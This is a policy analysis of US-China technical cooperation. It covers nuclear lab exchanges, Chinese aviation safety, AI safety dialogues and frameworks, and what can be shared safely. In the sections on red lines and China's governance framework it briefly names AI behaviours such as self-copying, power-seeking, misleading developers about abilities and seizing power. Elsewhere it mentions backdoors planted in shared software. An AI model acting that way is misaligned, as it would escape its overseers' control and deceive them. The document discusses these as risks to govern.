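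Some proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries analyse the tremors from mining explosions, so that monitors would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The weapons academy replied that this was outside its scope. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. A safety project that sounds harmless can therefore risk revealing a secret, and the side with the secret may be the only one able to recognise that risk.

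### What changed in Chinese nuclear security

Hecker found security and safety practices "lax or non-existent" when he toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre, in 1994. He reports dramatic improvement over some 40 visits to China in the next three decades. His testimony is valuable because he knew what to look for, but he had helped to create the programme he was judging, and he also credits China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

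The results that are easiest to count came later, before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, when American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. The Americans first had to convince their counterparts of the danger. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in their country. He says it took several visits and workshops to persuade them, using the examples of the 11 September 2001 attacks and nuclear material the Soviet Union had left at a test site in Kazakhstan.

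The episode bears on the disagreement between Sheehan and Gewirtz over whether Chinese officials take terrorist misuse of AI seriously. These nuclear specialists started out much as Sheehan describes officials today, and they changed their minds. But they also had an immediate reason to act, because Beijing was about to receive visitors from around the world. Officials who are warned about AI and biological weapons may have no such deadline.

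The effect on China's military sites is unclear. Hecker writes that the Americans cannot be sure how much of the civilian progress the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. He also writes that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. That belief assumes that the weapons academy learned from China's civilian institute, which is plausible, but no outsider has measured it.

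### The Cox Report and the end of the exchanges

In 1998 a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox began the inquiry that ended the laboratory programme. It first investigated whether two American companies had leaked missile technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. That October it extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China held details of American warheads, including the W88, which is carried by submarines.

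The committee's report was made public in 1999. Its chapter on *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* alleges that China stole classified information on seven American warheads. It lists espionage, reading open publications and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among the methods of collection. The accusation therefore extended to the exchanges, even though they dealt with locks, alarms and accounts.

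Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another of the three laboratories, rejected the suggestion that nobody had been in control. Their *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) maintains that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. The laboratory had an interest in defending itself, but Prindle had described the same supervision a year before the scandal. Hecker had even complained that the oversight group was stifling the programme, yet the controls that slowed the scientists down did not protect them politically.

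In 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence of espionage for the Director of Central Intelligence. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its own designs, more than to copy American warheads. The panel did not recommend ending scientific contacts, and asked for a separate assessment of their value for safety and non-proliferation. According to Hecker, Congress and the administration ignored this part.

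By then the suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. He spent months in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him. The *New York Times*, which had led the coverage, conceded in 2000 that its reporting had fallen short of its standards. Hecker calls Lee's security breaches egregious and has little sympathy for him, but notes that in almost thirty years nobody has proved the claims of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

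The exchanges did not recover. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the laboratories for several years. In 2003 and 2004 both sides tried to resume the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the Americans to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to the first statement but not the second. Hecker's Chinese contacts told him the general would not yield because the scandal had humiliated Chinese scientists as well as American ones, since the Cox Report had persuaded many people in China that the country's celebrated bomb-makers were thieves.

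Contacts with China's civilian institutes resumed, and university experts took on work that the laboratories could not do. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear specialists on terrorism and other dangers (Brandt and Hecker, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, 2023). In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed that the laboratories also resume contact, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The two governments opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit, reports that rivalry has since derailed the official work there, although experts met there unofficially in July 2026.

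### China's airlines

In the early 1990s Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world. A Russian-built jet crashed in Nanjing in July 1992, killing 107 people, and a Boeing 737 crashed near Guilin that November, killing all 141 on board. The Chinese recognized the problem without foreign experts having to persuade them. *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Chinese leaders publicly rebuked the country's aviation authority. The state newspaper *China Daily* blamed slack controls and broken rules.

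The Civil Aviation Administration of China, the national regulator, asked its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for help. According to *China Asserts Its Air Safety Bona Fides After Boeing Crash*, a 2019 press report, the FAA sent advisers and extensive information on how it regulated almost every detail of flying, and Chinese regulators adopted the same procedures. New York University's Marron Institute adds that Boeing and Airbus recognised the need for reform. Both companies wanted to sell aircraft in China, and passengers' fear of flying would reduce demand for them.

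The change in the record is large, though the sources measure it in different ways:

| Period | Chinese airlines' safety record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1992 to mid-1994 | Seven crashes, more than 500 deaths | Lewis |
| Mid-1994 to mid-1997 | One accident, 35 deaths | Lewis |
| 1990 to 2002 as a whole | A series of fatal crashes | Marron Institute |
| By 2007 | Recent fatal-accident rates below those of the United States and Europe | Pasztor |
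| 2008 to 2021 | Accident rate of large commercial aircraft far below the world's | Press report citing the UN's aviation agency |

The first two rows come from Lewis, a reporter for the trade publication FlightGlobal. At the old pace, there would have been ten or eleven crashes in the three years after July 1994, instead of one. Part of the improvement may have been luck, because any comparison that starts from the worst years is likely to show progress. Crashes later returned, and the Marron Institute dates the real turnaround to after 2002.

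The later comparisons use rates, so they account for the growth in flying. Pasztor (2007), in the *Wall Street Journal*, found that China had gone from worst to first in air safety while its airlines' flying hours often grew by more than 10% a year. The figure for 2008 to 2021 comes from *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?*, a news report that relies on the International Civil Aviation Organization. In 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed, which the USC U.S.-China Institute called the first major accident for a Chinese airline in almost a decade.

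Foreign help was only one cause of the improvement. In 1997 Lewis credited the Chinese regulator, which had spent heavily and announced a safety crackdown in July 1994. The airlines were also buying dozens of modern aircraft, and flying was becoming safer worldwide. CKGSB, a Beijing business school, cites the aviation specialist Zheng Lei's view that Chinese standards may even be too strict, because they limit the number of flights an airport may handle. That limit came from a Chinese regulator willing to annoy airlines, the largest of which are state-owned, and not from the FAA.

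No one can say how many of the avoided deaths to credit to the FAA, because its advice, the crackdown and the new aircraft came at about the same time. But the effect of the advice on Chinese practice is easier to trace than in the nuclear cases. Chinese officials asked for American procedures, received them and wrote them into their own rules, and crashes then became rare. By March 2019 the Chinese regulator no longer waited for the FAA to act. After a second crash of Boeing's new 737 Max that month, it grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

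Ding finds China's aviation record puzzling enough to study. He told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in both civil aviation and nuclear power, two fields where accidents are catastrophic. This is evidence against the assumption that Chinese institutions are generally bad at safety, but it does not show that they will be good at it with AI, whose failures are less visible.

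### Why did aviation do best?

| Condition | Coded locks, US and Soviet Union | Nuclear laboratories, US and China | Airlines, US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Very high, but the basic idea could be public | High; secrets ruled out some projects | Low |
| Commercial interest | None | Little | Large |
| Can outsiders see results? | Barely | Partly, at civilian sites | Yes; crashes are public |
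| Political protection | Little needed for a speech | Weak; one scandal ended the programme | Strong, but not complete |

Simple ideas could be passed on despite secrecy, but nobody could check what became of them. Secrecy also made the laboratory exchanges easier for opponents to attack. After China had stolen some weapons secrets by some route, the scientists could not easily prove that their conversations had played no part, because much of the evidence was classified. An FAA adviser who explains maintenance rules runs less risk of such an accusation.

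The aviation exchange had defenders outside the agencies that ran it because companies had a commercial interest in it. The USC U.S.-China Institute reports that Boeing made almost $14 billion in China in 2018 and delivered about a quarter of that year's jets there. Material accounting at a research institute near Beijing had no comparable supporters. Aviation still did not escape politics altogether, and in 2018 the Trump administration included jet engines in its tariffs on Chinese goods. A manufacturer's interest in sales also does not always serve safety, as the 737 Max showed.

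Visible results may matter most for the feedback loop. Chinese leaders could see from crashes that their rules were failing, and foreigners could later see from the crash record that the new rules were working, so neither side had to trust the other's reports. In the laboratories, success meant that nobody stole any nuclear material, which could also have been due to luck.

Three cases are too few to prove which condition made the difference, especially since aviation had nearly all the advantages at once. But the nuclear cases are evidence that working quietly on an uncontroversial subject does not reliably protect an exchange from politics. The laboratories chose material accounting partly because it was uncontroversial, but a dispute about satellites and warheads still ended the programme.

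### How AI differs

Governments owned the weapons and the laboratories, so officials could decide what to share and order their own people to use what they learned. Most frontier AI models, however, are developed by private companies. Boeing is also private, but it was selling aircraft to the Chinese airlines whose safety it wanted to improve, whereas OpenAI and DeepSeek are competitors. A crash in Guilin could lose Boeing a customer. An accident with a Chinese model would not lose OpenAI customers and might even win it some. American developers therefore have a weaker commercial reason to help than Boeing had, unless they fear that a serious accident in any country would bring strict regulation everywhere.

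AI also changes faster than either older technology. A coded lock remains useful for decades, and an airliner flies for twenty or thirty years under rules that change slowly. The laboratory programme took four years to go from official approval in July 1994 to its main demonstration in summer 1998. Four years before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. If specialists spent that long preparing a joint test, they would probably be testing models that nobody used any more. But the trust between them could outlast the test, which is an argument for starting early.

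Progress is also harder to measure in AI than in aviation. Aviation has an agreed definition of an accident and counts of flights, which together give an accident rate. AI has neither, and a company may be the only one to know that its system nearly did something dangerous. If an exchange on AI worked, its participants might struggle to show it, much as Hecker struggles to show the effect of exchanges on China's military sites.

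The last difference is that safety methods resemble capability methods more closely in AI than in nuclear weapons. A lock on a warhead does not make it more powerful, but other nuclear safety measures were harder to separate from weapons development. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since shown that the tests of those years also helped China develop lighter warheads, small enough for one missile to carry several. In AI, people who learn to find and correct a model's failures often also learn how to make it more useful.

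RAND suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk-management procedures and incident reporting with China than to cooperate on technical work. That would sacrifice some of the hands-on work that Ding considers essential for complex technology. But procedures can help a great deal where somebody has the authority to enforce them. The FAA's help to China was mostly a description of how it regulated airlines, and Chinese officials could ground any airline that ignored the rules China had copied.

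## Have contacts on AI already changed safety practice?

Chinese aviation had a crash record by which outsiders could judge it. AI has nothing comparable, so the evidence on seven years of US-China meetings consists mostly of documents and participants' recollections. A convincing case that a contact changed safety practice would need four things:

- a contact with a known date
- a later change in what a developer, regulator or armed force does
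- a traceable link between the two, such as a participant who went on to write the new rule or an official who credits the meeting
- no better explanation for the change

A joint statement or a new policy document changes safety practice only when somebody runs a test, holds back a model or designs a system differently because of it.

Changes in safety practice often have better explanations than US-China contacts. American developers publish their safety policies, so Chinese engineers can copy ideas from them without meeting anyone. A new model or an accident can alarm both countries at once, and a government can tighten its rules for domestic political reasons.

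Someone who looked only at the dates might, for example, credit US-China meetings with China's response to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, because the meetings were also discussing agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that several government agencies issued warnings about agents, began work on standards and assessed the cloud platforms on which people ran OpenClaw. A major standards body then published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

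A resemblance between two countries' policies is weak evidence that contacts influenced either one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a meeting influenced a Chinese policy. If it did, the policy has a 90% chance of resembling American ones. If it did not, the chance is still 70%, because its drafters have read the American policies. Finding a resemblance then raises the chance of influence only from 20% to about 24%.

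An acknowledgement would be much stronger evidence. If the authors would credit the meeting half the time when it had influenced them, and 5% of the time when it had not, an acknowledgement would raise the chance that it influenced them from 20% to 71%. The absence of one would lower that chance to 12%. But many meetings are confidential. If influenced authors would credit the meeting only 10% of the time, the absence of an acknowledgement would lower the chance only to 19%.

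### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The result participants cite most often is Biden and Xi's statement in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on this aim before the presidents. Colin Kahl, who led the dialogue's American side, said in a webinar two months after Lima that its members were proud to see the presidents endorse it (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, transcript, 2025).

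Others claim a larger role for the dialogue. The Brookings commentary *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these discussions with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision. At the webinar, Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the dialogue, traced the progress to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024.

The dates fit these claims, but the American government had reached the same position by a different route:

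| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue | Unofficial talks |
| 2021 | A US commission on AI recommends limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | American policy |
| 2022 | The US Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop; Britain and France make similar commitments | Western policy |
| November 2023 | The White House wants to discuss the subject with China | American diplomacy |
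| May 2024 | The two governments hold AI talks in Geneva | Official talks |
| August 2024 | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams publish their glossary | Unofficial talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima | Leaders' meeting |

Two former officials describe this route in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House, that the United States promise not to let AI decide on nuclear use. Pentagon officials found the suggestion odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI make that decision. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, says the US government then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when the 2022 review came out, so the idea may have come into the dialogue from the government.

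The dialogue is therefore not needed to explain the American position, but it may have helped change the Chinese one. In Lima, a reporter reminded Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that China had recently refused to join a declaration in Seoul against the use of AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not say what had changed in Beijing, and noted only that the presidents had reached no such agreement at their summit a year earlier (White House, *On-the-record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

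The official talks in Geneva are another possible cause, but BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that those talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions. Beijing may also have needed little persuading. An expert interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably accept the principle. Fu Ying or other well-connected participants may have made the case to Chinese leaders, but there is no public sign that they did.

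There is also no sign that anyone's practice changed. Sullivan said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and the American rule was already two years old. That rule is also broader than the joint statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, so it would plausibly cover an AI system that reads radar data and warns of incoming missiles.

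China's practice is harder to assess. Vaddi points out that to make the statement "real", each country would have to understand how the other's armed forces use AI, which both keep secret. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games for the dialogue, said at the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the American side was still waiting for Chinese ones.

Biden's officials had no assurance that Trump would keep to the statement. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted 118 to nine to demand human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States voted against the resolution, but China did not. The United States had not necessarily given up the principle, because Britain and France, which had made the same commitment in 2022, also voted no. The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, saying that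 it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over the technology.

Chinese scholars have since tried to build on the statement. In June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues suggested in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* extending the principle to other strategic weapons, with Track II talks to work out which ones. Five months later Bessent described the wider understanding on military AI from Shenzhen. The timing is consistent with the proposal having influenced that understanding, but nobody has shown a connection. Human control is also a general theme of Xi's, and he raised it at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*.

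### Is Track II only talk?

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, has heard people inside and outside government doubt that private citizens can make progress on such questions. He put this doubt to his colleague R. David Edelman, also a former official, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman replied that serving officials have no time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study on every question, so they rely on outsiders to explore the possibilities. Governments can use the results or ignore them, and can deny any connection with them. He said unofficial talks may produce better ideas than official ones, but did not claim that they have better access to power.

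This is a reasonable defence of the talks, but it also means their influence is hard to prove. If governments can adopt an idea without admitting where it came from, even successful talks will leave few traceable links. Participants can also wrongly believe that they had influence.

The output of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is easier to establish. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds and released project reports and three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Members of both delegations also wrote about military AI for Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Dong Ting of CISS told the webinar that the terminology group looked for shared definitions and also tried to find out why the two countries understood phrases like "meaningful human control" differently.

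Schneider's war games had a similar purpose. She wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without saying which country owned the weapon. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop the accident from escalating into a larger war. The games revealed misunderstandings, and each team's choice of scenarios showed the other what it feared most. An officer or official who had played might handle a real accident better, though no case has tested this.

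Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, made the boldest claim at the webinar. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. He believes the memos helped answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service on the grounds that the other country didn't understand the dangers and would take no precautions. Sheehan argues that each country should know the other's safety practices, and he hopes for the same effect. But Meserole didn't name any weapon or programme that anyone had delayed as a result of the memos.

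Not all participants claim success. Xiao Qian thinks the dialogue achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among experts, but admits that tension between the governments limited progress. Hass describes the progress as "jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden steps forward. This may be true of any difficult negotiation, and it makes failure hard to recognise because a breakthrough could always follow an unproductive year.

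### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety publish their conclusions, so outsiders can compare them with what companies and governments do afterwards. In March 2024, participants signed a list of red lines in Beijing. It rules out AI systems that copy themselves, help with weapons, seek power, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about such abilities. There is no public sign that any laboratory or government has adopted the list.

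Something similar did happen two months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to decide which levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

Going by the timing, the Beijing meeting could have had an influence. However, Anthropic published a policy with thresholds of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI did so in December, both before the red lines. The scientists may have taken the idea from the companies, or both groups may have taken it from earlier research.

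The scientists do have access to people in the industry. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang on the steering committee, together with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. If one of those developers adopted a test and credited this group, that would be far better evidence that contacts had changed safety practice than another signed statement. The members serve as individuals, though, and cannot commit their organisations.

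### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up risk management teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety measures and support research on frontier risks.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier, which Zhipu also signed. But the Chinese companies left out the central promise from Seoul, which was to set a threshold for intolerable risk and stop on reaching it.

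Zhipu is a possible link, because it had inside knowledge of what the Western companies had agreed. The other 16 companies didn't need its help, since anyone could read the Seoul text. The Seoul summit also included many countries, so even a proven link would be little evidence about working-level contacts between the United States and China.

It would matter more if the signatories had changed how they test. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says China's rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that red-teamed every new model because of the promise it signed would therefore be doing more than the rules require.

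Independent measurements of the models show no clear common effect. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the measured cyber, biological and chemical risks of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell over about a year, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent had all signed the commitments, so signing cannot explain why their results differed. The declines might reflect better safeguards, but no evidence connects them to meetings with Americans.

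### The Shanghai risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI came much closer to Western practice with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework they published in July 2025. It defines red lines (outcomes that developers must not allow) and yellow lines (early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards) for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation of people and loss of control.

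A yellow line works much like the thresholds in American companies' policies. If a model began to solve laboratory problems that would help someone make a pathogen, the developer would have to examine it more closely and strengthen its protections before the model could give anyone real help with a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic follow the same logic, although they use different names and levels. The Shanghai authors also drew on general risk management standards, which industries used long before anyone worried about frontier AI.

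The institutions that produced the Shanghai framework have many foreign contacts. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, sits with Zhou and Meserole on the Singapore committee. But American frameworks had been public for almost two years when the Shanghai one appeared, so its authors could have learned from them without any meeting, and no acknowledgement has come to light that a particular US-China meeting shaped it. Contacts may have helped the authors understand what they had read, such as why an American company set a threshold at a particular point, but only they could confirm that.

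The framework matters more for practice than the company promises do, because Shanghai AI Lab has built tests for extreme risks and run them on models. But the framework is voluntary, and the lab cannot make other developers act on the results when it tests their models.

Chinese experts acknowledged a foreign example more openly when they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The association describes itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This is good evidence of foreign influence but weaker evidence that contacts mattered, because Chinese experts could have learned about those institutes from public sources.

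### Loss of control in China's official framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is official guidance, issued by a national standards committee in September 2024 and revised in September 2025. The 2024 version included loss of control as one item in a list of ethical risks, warning that AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from humans. Version 2.0 described loss of control as a threat to human survival and made preventing it one of the framework's guiding principles.

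Scientists who attended the International Dialogues in Venice or Shanghai could have influenced the revision. But if the red lines influenced either version, it was more likely the first, which appeared six months after the Beijing meeting and included two of the same dangers, self-copying and the pursuit of power.

Published research is a simpler explanation even for that match. In March 2023 OpenAI released an account of the tests on GPT-4, including one of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Chinese officials could have learned of the danger from this account or from many other papers.

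The revision also followed a year of changes in China. Chinese models had become more powerful with DeepSeek's R1, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks. Officials revising a safety framework a few months later had good reason to give the gravest risks more space, whether or not anyone had talked to Americans.

Contacts with foreign scientists may have persuaded some Chinese institutions that loss of control is urgent, but they did not persuade all of them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk from human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

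### More Chinese papers on frontier safety

Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% from June 2025 to April 2026. Research on the subject was already growing before then. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia report, counted almost 15 such papers a month over the six months to spring 2024. Their topics included removing dangerous knowledge from a model and testing whether it seeks power. Eleven research groups wrote a large share of the papers.

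The growth in Chinese safety research does not show that contacts had an effect. American researchers can read much of this work, so it could help both countries even if no meeting contributed to it. But more papers may not change practice, since a university team can publish a better test that no company uses. Chinese AI research was also growing quickly in general, and the figure does not show whether safety's share of it rose. More powerful models gave researchers more to study, and the foreign papers they built on were freely available.

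The whole increase occurred between May 2024 and September 2026, when the two governments held no official talks on AI. This makes it less likely that official talks caused the increase. Unofficial meetings continued during that period, so they remain a possible cause.

A better test would compare researchers who attended such meetings with similar ones who did not. If those who attended turned to frontier safety sooner, or began to use methods discussed at the meetings, contacts would be a more plausible explanation. The comparison would have to account for organisers' tendency to invite people who already work on safety.

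### Has China influenced American practice?

There is less evidence that China has influenced American practice. Sheehan believes that the United States could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, but he does not claim that it has. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. This brings American practice slightly closer to that of China, where developers have dealt with regulators for years, but the resemblance is loose and nobody involved has credited a Chinese example.

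On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the official talks, which suggests that Mythos did more to revive them than any Track II recommendation. Anthropic shared the model with a group of organisations, which has grown to 150, so that they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

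The memos Meserole described are the best candidate for Chinese influence on Americans. If American officials cut fewer corners because Chinese specialists had shown they understood how military AI could fail, the Chinese authors made American systems safer. But Meserole did not date the memos or identify any official who changed a decision after reading one.

Some influence may also have gone unnoticed. Concordia follows Chinese safety policies closely and publishes its findings in English, which makes foreign ideas in those policies easier to spot. No one seems to make a comparable effort to find Chinese ideas in American companies' policies. An American developer that had learned something useful from a Chinese laboratory might also prefer not to say so, given how Congress treated the nuclear scientists after the Cox Report.

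## What can be shared without strengthening a rival's dangerous capabilities?

After the Cox Report, American nuclear scientists had to answer the charge that their conversations with Chinese colleagues about locks and alarms had helped China build warheads. AI specialists would find a similar charge harder to answer, because some methods that make an AI system safer also make it more powerful.

### Capability spillover

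Capability spillover is the extent to which sharing a safety method also helps the recipient build more powerful or dangerous systems. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Developers use it to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes a model better at following instructions. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that a rival who learned such a method could build more useful systems of every kind, including offensive ones.

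Interpretability research, which only tries to understand what happens inside AI systems, can also strengthen a rival's capabilities. According to RAND, a few of its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs that are no safer than the old ones. Efficiency helps developers who are short of advanced chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

A safety measure can increase the danger without adding any capability if its owner then takes more risks. RAND compares this to a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. American policymakers saw a similar danger in giving Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons and treated it as a reason not to share them.

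The effect of a conversation also depends on what the rival would have learned without it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and that joint work between American and Chinese researchers includes AI safety. A published method reaches the rival whether or not officials meet, so a meeting can add only unpublished knowledge and explanations that make a published method easier to use.

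### What a conversation can give away

Specialists who discuss safety tests can also reveal how powerful their own country's AI is, even if they withhold the results. If a company has started testing for a dangerous skill, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that one of its unreleased models nearly has it. Guest and Williams call this unintended capabilities disclosure. They warn that a rival could use such information to prepare a defence, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess what it faces. They consider these security concerns better founded than the fear of speeding up a race, since mathematical models of AI races give conflicting results about the effect of disclosure.

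*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become, so that each can judge whether the other is approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. This is compatible with Guest and Williams' warning, which concerns only information that a government did not choose to release. A fact that an official might announce as a gesture of confidence could be a leak if an engineer mentioned it over dinner. Specialists therefore need to know before a meeting what their government allows them to say.

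Bucknall and colleagues describe two further dangers. First, work on AI can expose secrets about other subjects. For example, specialists might have to describe a power grid's defences to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to it. Second, a partner could use the cooperation to do deliberate harm, by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use, or by diverting shared computers to weapons research.

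### Four research areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research for these dangers. They divided capability spillover into two risks, because a leading country may care about both. One is that a joint discovery improves American and Chinese models equally, which would bring dangerous systems closer but leave the American lead unchanged. The other is that the Americans share a lesson only they knew, which would help China catch up.

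| Area | Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

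Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them. Drafters can also leave out secrets. For example, a standard could require developers to protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft without describing any company's defences. Countries have cooperated on encryption standards while keeping their own secure systems private.

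The main danger with protocols is political, because governments and companies sometimes promote standards that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations pushed through an international body and China then enforced on foreign companies. But they regard such misuse by Chinese participants as the exception.

Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true. For example, a verifier would check a developer's claim about the data used to train a model, rather than try to discover what the data was. If both sides agree on the claim in advance, the check need not reveal much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Measuring how much computing power went into a model also doesn't show anyone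 how to build a better one.

Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might notice how its security works, and a partner that helped design a checking method could build in a flaw that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. A chip cluster that can run a large safety experiment can also train a model for attacks, and a partner might tamper with the cluster. But each side might notice the other's misuse of a shared cluster more easily than the same work done at home. General software for running tests is much less sensitive. The international network of AI safety institutes has already used two such packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a trial.

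Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Many would be easy to share, such as tests for false or biased statements and checks for whether the test questions were in a model's training data. Chinese specialists could help Americans test how models behave in Chinese. The higher risk ratings are mainly for tests of dangerous skills.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements of risk and don't compare benefits. Protocols may look safe partly because they transfer little new knowledge. They may still be worth sharing, because American aviation rules that were routine to the FAA were new and valuable to Chinese regulators.

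Verifying a claim about a model does not by itself make the model safer, and many of the methods are immature. For example, Bucknall and colleagues describe mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour as severely underdeveloped for language models. Verification would be most useful for enforcing a binding agreement, but it could also strengthen the feedback loop by reducing how much each side has to trust the other. If a Chinese laboratory could prove that it had run a test and obtained a certain result, American specialists would not have to take its word for it.

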